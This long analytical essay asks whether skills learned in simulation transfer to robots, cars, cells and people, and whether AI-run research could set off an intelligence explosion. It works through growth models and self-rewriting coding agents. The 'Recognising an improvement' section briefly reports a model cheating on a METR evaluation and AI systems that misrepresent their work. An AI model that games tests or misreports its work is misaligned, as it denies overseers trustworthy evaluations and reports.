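For stacking, automatic randomisation lowered the simulated score but raised the real one, so developers who compared only simulated scores would have chosen the worse method. The third method tuned the simulation using feedback on how realistic it looked, and shrank the gap between simulated and real scores to between 4 and 8 points. It also gave the robot more than one kind of sensing, so the tuning may not account for all of the improvement. Across six tasks, this method succeeded in 78.2% of real attempts without any real demonstrations.

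Another remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. Suppose a motor's data sheet lists a certain twisting force for each unit of electric current, but friction in the gears absorbs a fifth of it. A policy trained on the data sheet's figures will grip too weakly. An engineer can measure the force at several currents and put the measured curve into the simulator. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes this kind of calibration for a robot hand, along with a simulated sense of touch. Its model of the motors also includes uncertainty about how they respond, which combines the two remedies. Measurement determines the middle of the range and randomisation covers what the measurements missed, though engineers can correct only the errors they think to measure.

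Developers can also finish training on real data, or mix real data in from the start. *DEXTERA* (2026) reconstructed a real scene in simulation from a single image and trained three kinds of policy on six combinations of task and robot. Trained on simulated data alone, the policies succeeded in 35.0%, 15.8% and 36.7% of real attempts. Training on equal shares of simulated data and a limited number of real demonstrations raised these rates to 62.5%, 55.8% and 67.5%.

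When the researchers replayed simulated movements on real robots, 343 of 390 attempts (88%) succeeded, so the physics doesn't seem to have been the main problem. A replay follows a fixed sequence, whereas a policy has to look at the scene and decide what to do, so much of the remaining loss probably came from seeing and reacting. However, the replays may have covered easier tasks. The real data also raised the policies' average success rate in the simulator from 62.4% to 67.3%.

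### From a Rubik's Cube to racing drones

The robot hand that Lee mentions in his essay relied on the first remedy. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a neural network on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The simulator began with fixed settings, then varied the cube's size, its weight and the friction of the fingers more widely whenever the network did well. The real hand then coped with things nobody had simulated, such as wearing a rubber glove and being prodded with a toy giraffe.

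An ordinary program calculated the moves needed to solve the cube, and the network only controlled the fingers. The best version used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. The hand solved a moderately scrambled cube in six out of ten attempts and the hardest scramble in two out of ten. With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%.

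Seven years later, transfer works very well for some kinds of movement and only moderately for others. *Closing the Reality Gap* reports that simulation-trained walking is now in widespread industrial use on four-legged and humanoid robots, which can cross uneven ground and do flips without training in the real world. Turning an object within a hand remains difficult, which the paper attributes to poor touch sensors and poor models of the motors. Slipping is also a bigger problem for a hand, which can drop the object, than for a walking robot, which can recover from a small slip.

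Grasping is in between. *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) tested one policy, designed to work on hands of different shapes, on three real hands, with ten objects in five positions each. The hands succeeded in 88%, 86% and 72% of attempts. All three did well with a wine glass, but the least successful hand grasped a toy dog and a plastic hammer in only two of five tries each.

Results are much worse for tasks in which the robot has to understand what an object is for. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five policies only in simulation and then tested them on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks. The best policy put a banana on a plate in 40% of attempts, poured from a scoop in 30% and hung a mug on a rack in 10%, and it averaged 25% over the four tasks. Two of the other policies almost never succeeded. But the same tasks were hard in simulation too, and the policies ranked in the same order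 there. A low score on the real arm can therefore mean that the policy never learned the task, which is a failure of claim A and not of transfer.

None of these robots is better than a person. Drone racing is the clearest case of simulation producing better-than-human physical skill. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift in simulation and raced it against three human champions. It won 15 of 25 races. In April 2025, a Delft University of Technology drone with a control network also trained in simulation beat three former champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

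The simulation lemma can be a poor forecast of real performance, as Swift shows. Swift chose a new action about 100 times a second, so a 17-second race had roughly 1,700 steps. With an error probability of 0.001 per step, the lemma would allow the real success rate to differ from the simulated one by up to 82 percentage points. The actual loss was much smaller because the drone kept measuring its position and correcting its course.

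Swift's training also required real data. Its developers recorded some real flights, measured how the drone's movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulation before the final training. Racing is an unusually favourable task because the course is known, the score is a time, and the air behaves much the same from lap to lap. Swift depended on those conditions, whereas a human pilot can cope with different lighting or carry on after a light collision.

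### Driving in a simulated city

Driving is harder because other people are part of the environment. In August 2021, Waymo (2021) reported more than 20 million miles of autonomous driving on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation. But the company also said that its simulator drew on those road miles and on data from other companies (quoted in Oitzman, 2021, *Waymo SimulationCity is a powerful tool for testing autonomous driving*).

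In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a different kind of simulator built on Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Older driving simulators learned only from recordings made by the company's own cars. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce laser sensor readings as well as camera images. Engineers can take a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way, or add snow by typing a request. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive as a Waymo car would perceive it. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac, none of which a fleet could easily record in large numbers.

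This partly answers Lee's complaint that a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include, because video from the internet contains many things that no Waymo engineer has seen. But Waymo published pictures and no measurements of accuracy, so it hasn't shown that the simulated elephant walks like a real one.

In September 2026, Waymo compared over 270 million driverless miles in five US cities, up to the end of June, with human driving. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

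This is the company's own analysis. An earlier version, which covered 220 million miles and gave similar results, included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and was peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also limits the comparison to surface streets, so the results don't cover freeways. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over the distance in the current analysis, which is too few to establish much yet about whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths.

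Waymo's cars have struggled on freeways. They already crashed less often than the average driver in January 2024, when Lee listed three weaknesses on Understanding AI: the cars got confused by unusual traffic patterns, had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and didn't carry passengers on freeways. Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company paused the service in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the service in July.

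On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

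On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car had followed an officer's directions and had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. The recalls closely match Lee's list from almost three years earlier.

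Waymo's simulator could produce a flooded street in February, but by May the company had paused its service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble in flash floods. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions another recall, after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo had trained the cars in simulated floods, or how closely the simulated water matched real water.

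These events support only part of Lee's argument. He wrote that Waymo had not reached superhuman driving, but it now clearly has at avoiding injuries on city streets. Those streets are full of people, and he had thought that simplified simulated people would greatly limit what the cars could learn from simulation. But the record doesn't show that simulation produced the improvement, since Waymo's miles on real roads grew more than thirteenfold after 2021. His explanation of where the cars would keep failing has held up well.

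The failures don't fully fit the sceptics' remedy either. Waymo's cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, so they don't lack real experience of cones and barriers. At that rate, a fleet that mishandled one zone in a million would cause an incident about every 100 days. Rare failures are hard to remove with real or simulated data, though a simulator can repeat a failure thousands of times once somebody knows what to simulate.

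### Simulated cells

In biology, the basic laws are less of a problem than the number of interacting parts. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and many of them affect the activity of others. Researchers have therefore tried to learn a simulator from data. They measure gene activity in millions of cells and train a neural network to predict how a cell would respond to a change. With an accurate network, an AI could try billions of treatments in simulation and send only the best to a laboratory.

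Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). One test used experiments in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of raising the other half. The researchers compared them with a rule that adds the two single effects. If raising gene A increases the activity of a third gene by 2 units and raising gene B increases it by 1, the rule predicts an increase of 3 for the pair.

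Every network had a larger error than the addition rule. This is a serious weakness because the rule assumes that genes never interact, and predicting those interactions is the main reason to want a simulator. A policy trained in one of these networks would mostly learn the network's mistakes. The test covers models available by 2025 and a few kinds of cell, so better data or newer models may change this result.

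A more encouraging example comes from chemistry. *Optimizing Chemical Reactions with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and Zare, 2017) describes a program designed to find good conditions for a reaction, such as the temperature and flow rate, in as few experiments as possible. The program first trained on random mathematical functions with several peaks, which contained no chemistry, and learned to choose what to try next based on the results so far. On real reactions, it then needed 71% fewer steps than a leading general-purpose search method, and it found the best conditions for four reactions within half an hour each.

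This supports Clune's idea that the ability to learn may transfer where specific knowledge doesn't. The program still had to run real experiments for every new reaction. This was practical because reactions run very fast in the tiny droplets it used. If each experiment took a month, even an efficient search would be slow.

### Simulated people

Police officers, customers and voters are hard to simulate because nobody has equations for their behavior. Language models are a rough substitute because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues tested how good the substitute is.

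Researchers recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI system interview each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and answered them again two weeks later because people don't always give the same answers twice.

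The simulated people matched the real answers 69% of the time. The real people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations did about 85% as well as the people themselves ($0.69 / 0.81 \approx 0.85$). When the model was given only a person's age, sex, race and political views, it did about 71% as well. The interview helped considerably, which agrees with Lee's point that a simulator of people needs data about what is in their heads.

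The researchers also repeated five published social experiments, and the same four of the five effects appeared in both the real and the simulated participants. Agreement between the two groups was weaker in economic games, where people decide how much money to share or to trust somebody with.

These are good results for predicting survey answers, but training an AI would test the simulation much harder. A program that practised negotiating with the simulated people for a million rounds would search for whatever made them agree, and might find a phrase that persuades the language model but no human being. Park and colleagues didn't train anything against their simulations, so their study measures how accurate a simulator is under ordinary questions, but doesn't test whether skills learned in it carry over to real people.

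### The evidence by domain

The domains differ in what a simulator can get right and in how much somebody had to measure first:

| Domain | Accuracy of the simulator | Source of its data | Observed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Exact | The rules | Complete, since the simulated game is the real one |
| Software work | Often exact for the programs, rough for simulated customers | Copies of real software | Gains on unfamiliar software, mostly in short tasks |
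| Walking robots and drones | Good after calibration | Mechanics and measurements of the machine | Strong, including wins over champion drone pilots |
| Robot arms and hands | Fair, with contact the weak point | Mechanics, images and measurements of motors | Uneven, from 25% to about 90% success depending on the task |
| Driving | Apparently good for ordinary traffic, unknown for rare events | Millions of road miles and, since 2026, general video | Far fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets, but repeated failures at closed lanes and with police |
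| Cells | Poor for combinations of genes | Laboratory experiments | Little reason to expect any from the models of 2025 |
| Human behaviour | Fair for survey answers, weaker for economic games | Long interviews and human writing | Untested for policies trained against simulated people |

Claim B is therefore true for some domains and unsupported for others. The strong results come from domains where people know the rules or can measure the machine, and where the system can correct itself while it runs. The software row matters most for AI research, and the main uncertainty is how far its gains extend to long tasks.

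### An experiment that would settle it

The sceptics and the supporters expect different things to happen when developers add simulated practice without adding real data. The lemma shows why this is the right test. For any trained policy $\pi$, the same steps as before give

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big] + 2B$$

The term in brackets is the policy's regret inside the simulator, and more practice can bring it close to zero. The second term depends on the simulator's accuracy, which practice doesn't change.

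An experimenter would fix the amount of real data, including the data used to build the simulator. She would then train policies with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much simulated experience and test each of them in the world. If real performance kept rising, a lack of practice would have been the limit, and supporters could reasonably expect more computing power to produce more real skill. If real performance levelled off while the simulated score kept rising, the simulator's errors would be the limit. Real performance might even fall, as it did in the code-repair experiments of Choi and colleagues.

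*Zero-HLM* (2026) describes a small version of this experiment with a humanoid robot that has to walk to a table and handle objects. The researchers trained GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot model, on simulated or real demonstrations. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the robot completed 43.3% of its tasks in the real world, compared with 46.7% with 100 real ones. They then generated 800 simulated demonstrations that covered more starting positions, table locations and objects. The robot trained on these succeeded 69% of the time in five real situations outside the original set-up, compared with 23% for the robot trained on 100 real demonstrations.

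The result favours simulation because the improvement required no additional real data. But the comparison changes the number, variety and source of the demonstrations at once, and 800 real demonstrations might have done as well or better. An eightfold increase is also far smaller than the thousandfold increases that a simulation route to superhuman ability would rely on.

A convincing study would need far more real-world trials than robotics papers usually report. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 1,500 real attempts with each policy to tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 65% of the time.

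## Would simulation set off an intelligence explosion?

Robotics experiments need so many real attempts because a simulated robot is only a model of a real one. AI research is easier in this respect because a neural network exists only on computers, so training one there and measuring the result is a real test. Claim C, that simulation speeds up the development of better AI, therefore covers two quite different possibilities.

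One possible route to an intelligence explosion is to train agents in simulated worlds until they are generally capable, then have them do AI research. For this to work, the agents would have to become capable in simulation, transfer that ability to research, and do the research better than people. Progress so far has been limited. SIMA 2, for example, improved at games while the models that set and graded its tasks stayed the same.

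AI systems could instead take over AI research directly. Suppose an AI agent has an idea for changing how a training program adjusts a network. It edits the code, trains one small network the old way and another the new way, and compares their errors on the same test. This experiment doesn't use a simulator, so it has no simulator error, and the agent doesn't need to know how a full glass tips over or what a police officer means by a gesture. If the new method works, the agent's developers can start using it almost at once.

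Chan and colleagues also say that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and find out which ones speed up their own progress, while advances in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier results from the real world.

An agent could therefore become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at most other things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the abilities that help with AI research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". In their model, only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and games and slower progress in messier work.

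Simulation still plays a part in this second route. Language models learn much of their programming skill in RL environments, and the learning rule Disco57 came out of experiments on simulated games. But if AI research accelerated in this way, simulated kitchens and cities would have contributed little.

### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Other technologies have similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips, but people still do much of the work. The AI loop gets stronger as AI does a larger share of the research.

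The workforce could be enormous. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. The division gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, against the thousands of researchers whom the leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models. It also only counts heads, and 20 million copies of the same researcher might have much the same ideas.

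### How long does the next doubling take?

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software. It doubles when, say, a model of the same ability needs half as much computation to run. Let $E$ be the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

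$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the *returns to research effort*.

When AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, because software that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting $E = kA$ into the equation and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

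$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies this rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. In the simplest case $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1/r$, and then

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the current doubling time for training efficiency. If the first doubling takes that long, the formula gives:

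| Returns to research $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 21 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7 weeks |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 1 week |

Software never stops improving when $r$ is below 1, but the improvements come further and further apart. When $r$ is above 1, they come closer and closer together, and the equation produces infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues say that real limits rule out infinite progress, and that $r$ must drop below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

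The best available estimates of $r$ come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90% ranges extend below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

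The value of $\lambda$ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$ times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1 for this reason. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. With $r = 1.2$, it takes about three years and 20 doublings, which means software a million times better than today's. Software is more likely to reach a limit before a millionfold improvement than before the 500-fold improvement needed in Chan and colleagues' version.

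All these figures assume that AI does all the research, that doubling the quality of software has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, that $r$ stays constant, and that nothing else runs short. The estimates of $r$ could also be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they don't allow for one brilliant researcher achieving what a million mediocre ones can't.

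### Chips for experiments

An AI researcher needs chips to test ideas, and the number of chips can't double overnight. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$.

Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally at first. The supply of chips then stays fixed while the number of researchers grows 10,000-fold. If $\sigma = 2$, the two inputs are good substitutes, and the effective research effort rises about 2,550-fold:

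$$\left(0.5\sqrt{1} + 0.5\sqrt{10{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}550$$

If $\sigma = 0.5$, effort doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could push it any further.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so they could measure how far the companies shifted from people to chips. The shift was large, giving an estimate of $\sigma = 2.58$, which is well within the range that would allow an explosion.

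Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to stay close to the size of the largest models as those models grow. Such experiments have become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

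The data can't settle which version is right. It consists of 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the numbers are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. For the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, which they admit could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, although this estimate may use a different definition of research.

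The usual reply is that researchers can experiment on small models. If a training run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. But a small network that stands in for a large one is a kind of simulation, so the question of whether results transfer also arises in research done entirely on computers.

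Some methods transfer badly in this sense. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. In an extreme case, capability might equal $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $T$ is computing power. With $T$ fixed at 10, better algorithms (a higher $A$) could raise capability from 10 to 100 and no further. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and might find others if the supply of chips stopped growing.

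A fixed thousandfold saving also helps only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

### Can simulation replace the missing data?

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of human-written internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028.

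Genewein and colleagues think that training on a model's own actions could ease this shortage, and they count such training as a form of recursive improvement. A model that writes or selects better training data for its successor speeds up AI research even if it contributes no original ideas about algorithms, and they think this is plausibly happening already.

Simulated worlds could contribute directly to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote a researcher who believes that most progress in AI comes from better data. If that is right, building better training environments is a central part of AI research, and an AI system that built them well would be improving its successors through simulation. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and that AI could help to design them. The self-play experiments in code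 repair are a small example of this, though the one with less human guidance drifted towards bugs that no programmer would write.

Generating data through simulation takes computing power. Genewein and colleagues mention that large-scale simulations could use much of the computing power added over the next decade, leaving less for running models. A laboratory that overcame its data shortage this way could worsen its shortage of chips. It would still lack any facts about the world that nobody had put into the simulations.

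### Recognising an improvement

A system that improves itself has to tell which changes are improvements. This *evaluation problem* is easy for goals that anybody can measure, such as how fast a program runs or how well a network predicts the next word. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

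"Better at research" is much harder to check. Suppose that at each step a laboratory has two possible changes, one that makes the system 10% better and one that makes it 10% worse. If its tests pick the right one nine times out of ten, then after 100 steps the system has improved by a factor of

$$1.1^{90} \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1{,}850$$

If the tests are right only six times out of ten, the improvement is

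$$1.1^{60} \times 0.9^{40} \approx 4.5$$

The ideas are equally good in both cases, and only the tests differ.

Real tests are often poor. METR, for example, couldn't get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. Reward hacking would be especially harmful in a loop where each AI helps build the next, since a model that fooled the tests would then help build its successor. More simulated tests wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because each one also needs a grader.

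An AI that does research may also be an unreliable judge of its own work. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat and misrepresent what they have done. People can check the claims, but then the loop can't run faster than they can check.

### Waiting for the training run

Even if the idea behind a new model is perfect, the model can't help with research until it has been trained. The largest training runs take three months or more.

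Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what this delay does to the loop. His model borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. He defines a reproduction number for improvements:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The $\sigma$ in this formula is the rate at which research gets harder, not the elasticity from the discussion of chips. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, each cycle's improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle.

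The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most $\mathcal{R}$ per cycle. If $\mathcal{R} = 2$ and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are. Only a shorter cycle raises this limit.

Laboratories can shorten training by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods that reach the same ability in less time. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much time these measures can save.

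Burtsev's model also implies that fast progress doesn't show that $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, because more money and more chips can speed up research without making it self-amplifying. And $\mathcal{R}$ can be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 in every company. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal value of 0.7, and each passes on 0.5 to the other through published papers, shared tools and departing staff. The combined value is 1.2, but a laboratory that measured only its internal value would miss this.

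### The tenth that stays slow

Some work can't go faster because it involves waiting for matter to do something. Suppose a tenth of the time in a project goes on such work, and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

With $s = 100$ this is 9.2, and it cannot exceed 10. Tasks that only people can do have the same effect as long as people keep doing them at their old speed.

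If simulation replaced four fifths of the slow tests and took almost no time itself, the slow part would shrink from a tenth of the original project to a fiftieth, and the limit would rise from 10 to 50. If it replaced 99% of them, the limit would be 1,000. The limit therefore depends on how accurate the simulators are, which differs greatly from field to field. A saving of 71%, like the one in the experiment on chemical reactions, would raise it to about 34. For combinations of genes, the simulators of 2025 would replace hardly any tests, so the limit would stay close to 10.

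Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates the limit with a toy model. An agent must find useful discoveries among many worthless hypotheses, and can confirm each one only by testing it. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were fast and 902 when they were slow. Luuk had made the slow tests 100 times longer, so the result mostly follows from that assumption. But the model does show that even an agent with perfect judgement about what to test still has to run the tests.

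A tenfold limit wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since it would still allow three years of progress in under four months. Most AI research needs few physical tests, so the tenth that stays slow is more likely to consist of long training runs or decisions that people insist on making. Physical tests matter more for getting from an intelligence explosion to a technological singularity, which would need new medicines, materials and factories. Chan and colleagues accept that even broadly superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

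Slow progress in one part of AI research can also cut an apparent explosion short. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total use falls to 50.5% of its original level, so the system becomes just under twice as efficient. Further progress then has to come from the process that AI can't improve. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If code already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, its speed can at most double.

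### Inside and outside a fast world

How fast an explosion appears also depends on the observer. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, considers a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. Hutter distinguishes a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. Participants would experience events quite differently from outsiders, and he argues that who, if anyone, perceives an intelligence explosion depends on what speeds up.

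Suppose a simulated research institute runs 1,000 times faster than the world outside. In five weeks, people outside see it publish about a century of work. If everything inside runs at the same higher speed, the researchers don't notice anything unusual, and they experience the full century it takes to do the work.

They do notice their speed when they need something from outside. A three-month laboratory test takes about 250 years of their time. They would have strong reason to build simulators instead of waiting, but little new data with which to correct them. The faster such a society ran, the more it would have to rely on what it already knew about the world. This would hinder mathematicians only slightly, but it would leave biologists almost unable to run experiments.

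### Programs that rewrite themselves

Small versions of the loop already exist. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* of 2025 replaced them with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that directs it. The agent writes modified versions of its own code, a program tests each version on coding tasks, and the versions go into an archive from which later ones can start.

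The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements can build on themselves because rewriting an agent is a coding task, so a better coder is also better at improving itself. The argument doesn't extend to other skills, such as writing poetry, because getting better at them wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code. People also wrote the part of the system that directed its search for improvements, and the machine couldn't change that part.

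Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this part editable too. A *hyperagent* contains both the code that does a task and the code that looks for improvements, and it can rewrite either. On a standard set of coding tasks, its success rate rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%. It did better on two other tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot in simulation. These are the median scores on problems that played no part in the search:

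| Task | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, adapted by people | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions on papers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Writing robot rewards | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. The difference between the hyperagents and the version that people had adapted was also not statistically significant, but the hyperagents reached that level without human adaptation.

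Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks, froze the part that looks for improvements, and had it develop agents for the new task of marking solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original improver typically achieved nothing in 50 rounds, while the experienced ones achieved large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task-solving code that came with it. Hyperagents had learned, among other things, to keep a memory between rounds and to track their own performance. Chalmers would call such a method extendible.

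Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement. The hyperagents rewrote only the code around each agent's language model, not the model itself, and people chose the tasks and evaluation method, which stayed fixed. A complete loop would also have to produce a better language model, which takes far more computing power and is again limited by chips, data and training time.

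### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The large laboratories now use AI throughout their research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, it also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

The second figure is rising very fast, but a share of the work isn't the same as a gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only

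$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. AI presumably also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain may be larger, unless people spend much of the time they save on checking AI's work.

Staff give higher estimates. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more lines don't necessarily contain more ideas. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

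Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. (They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.) In their model it would if

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

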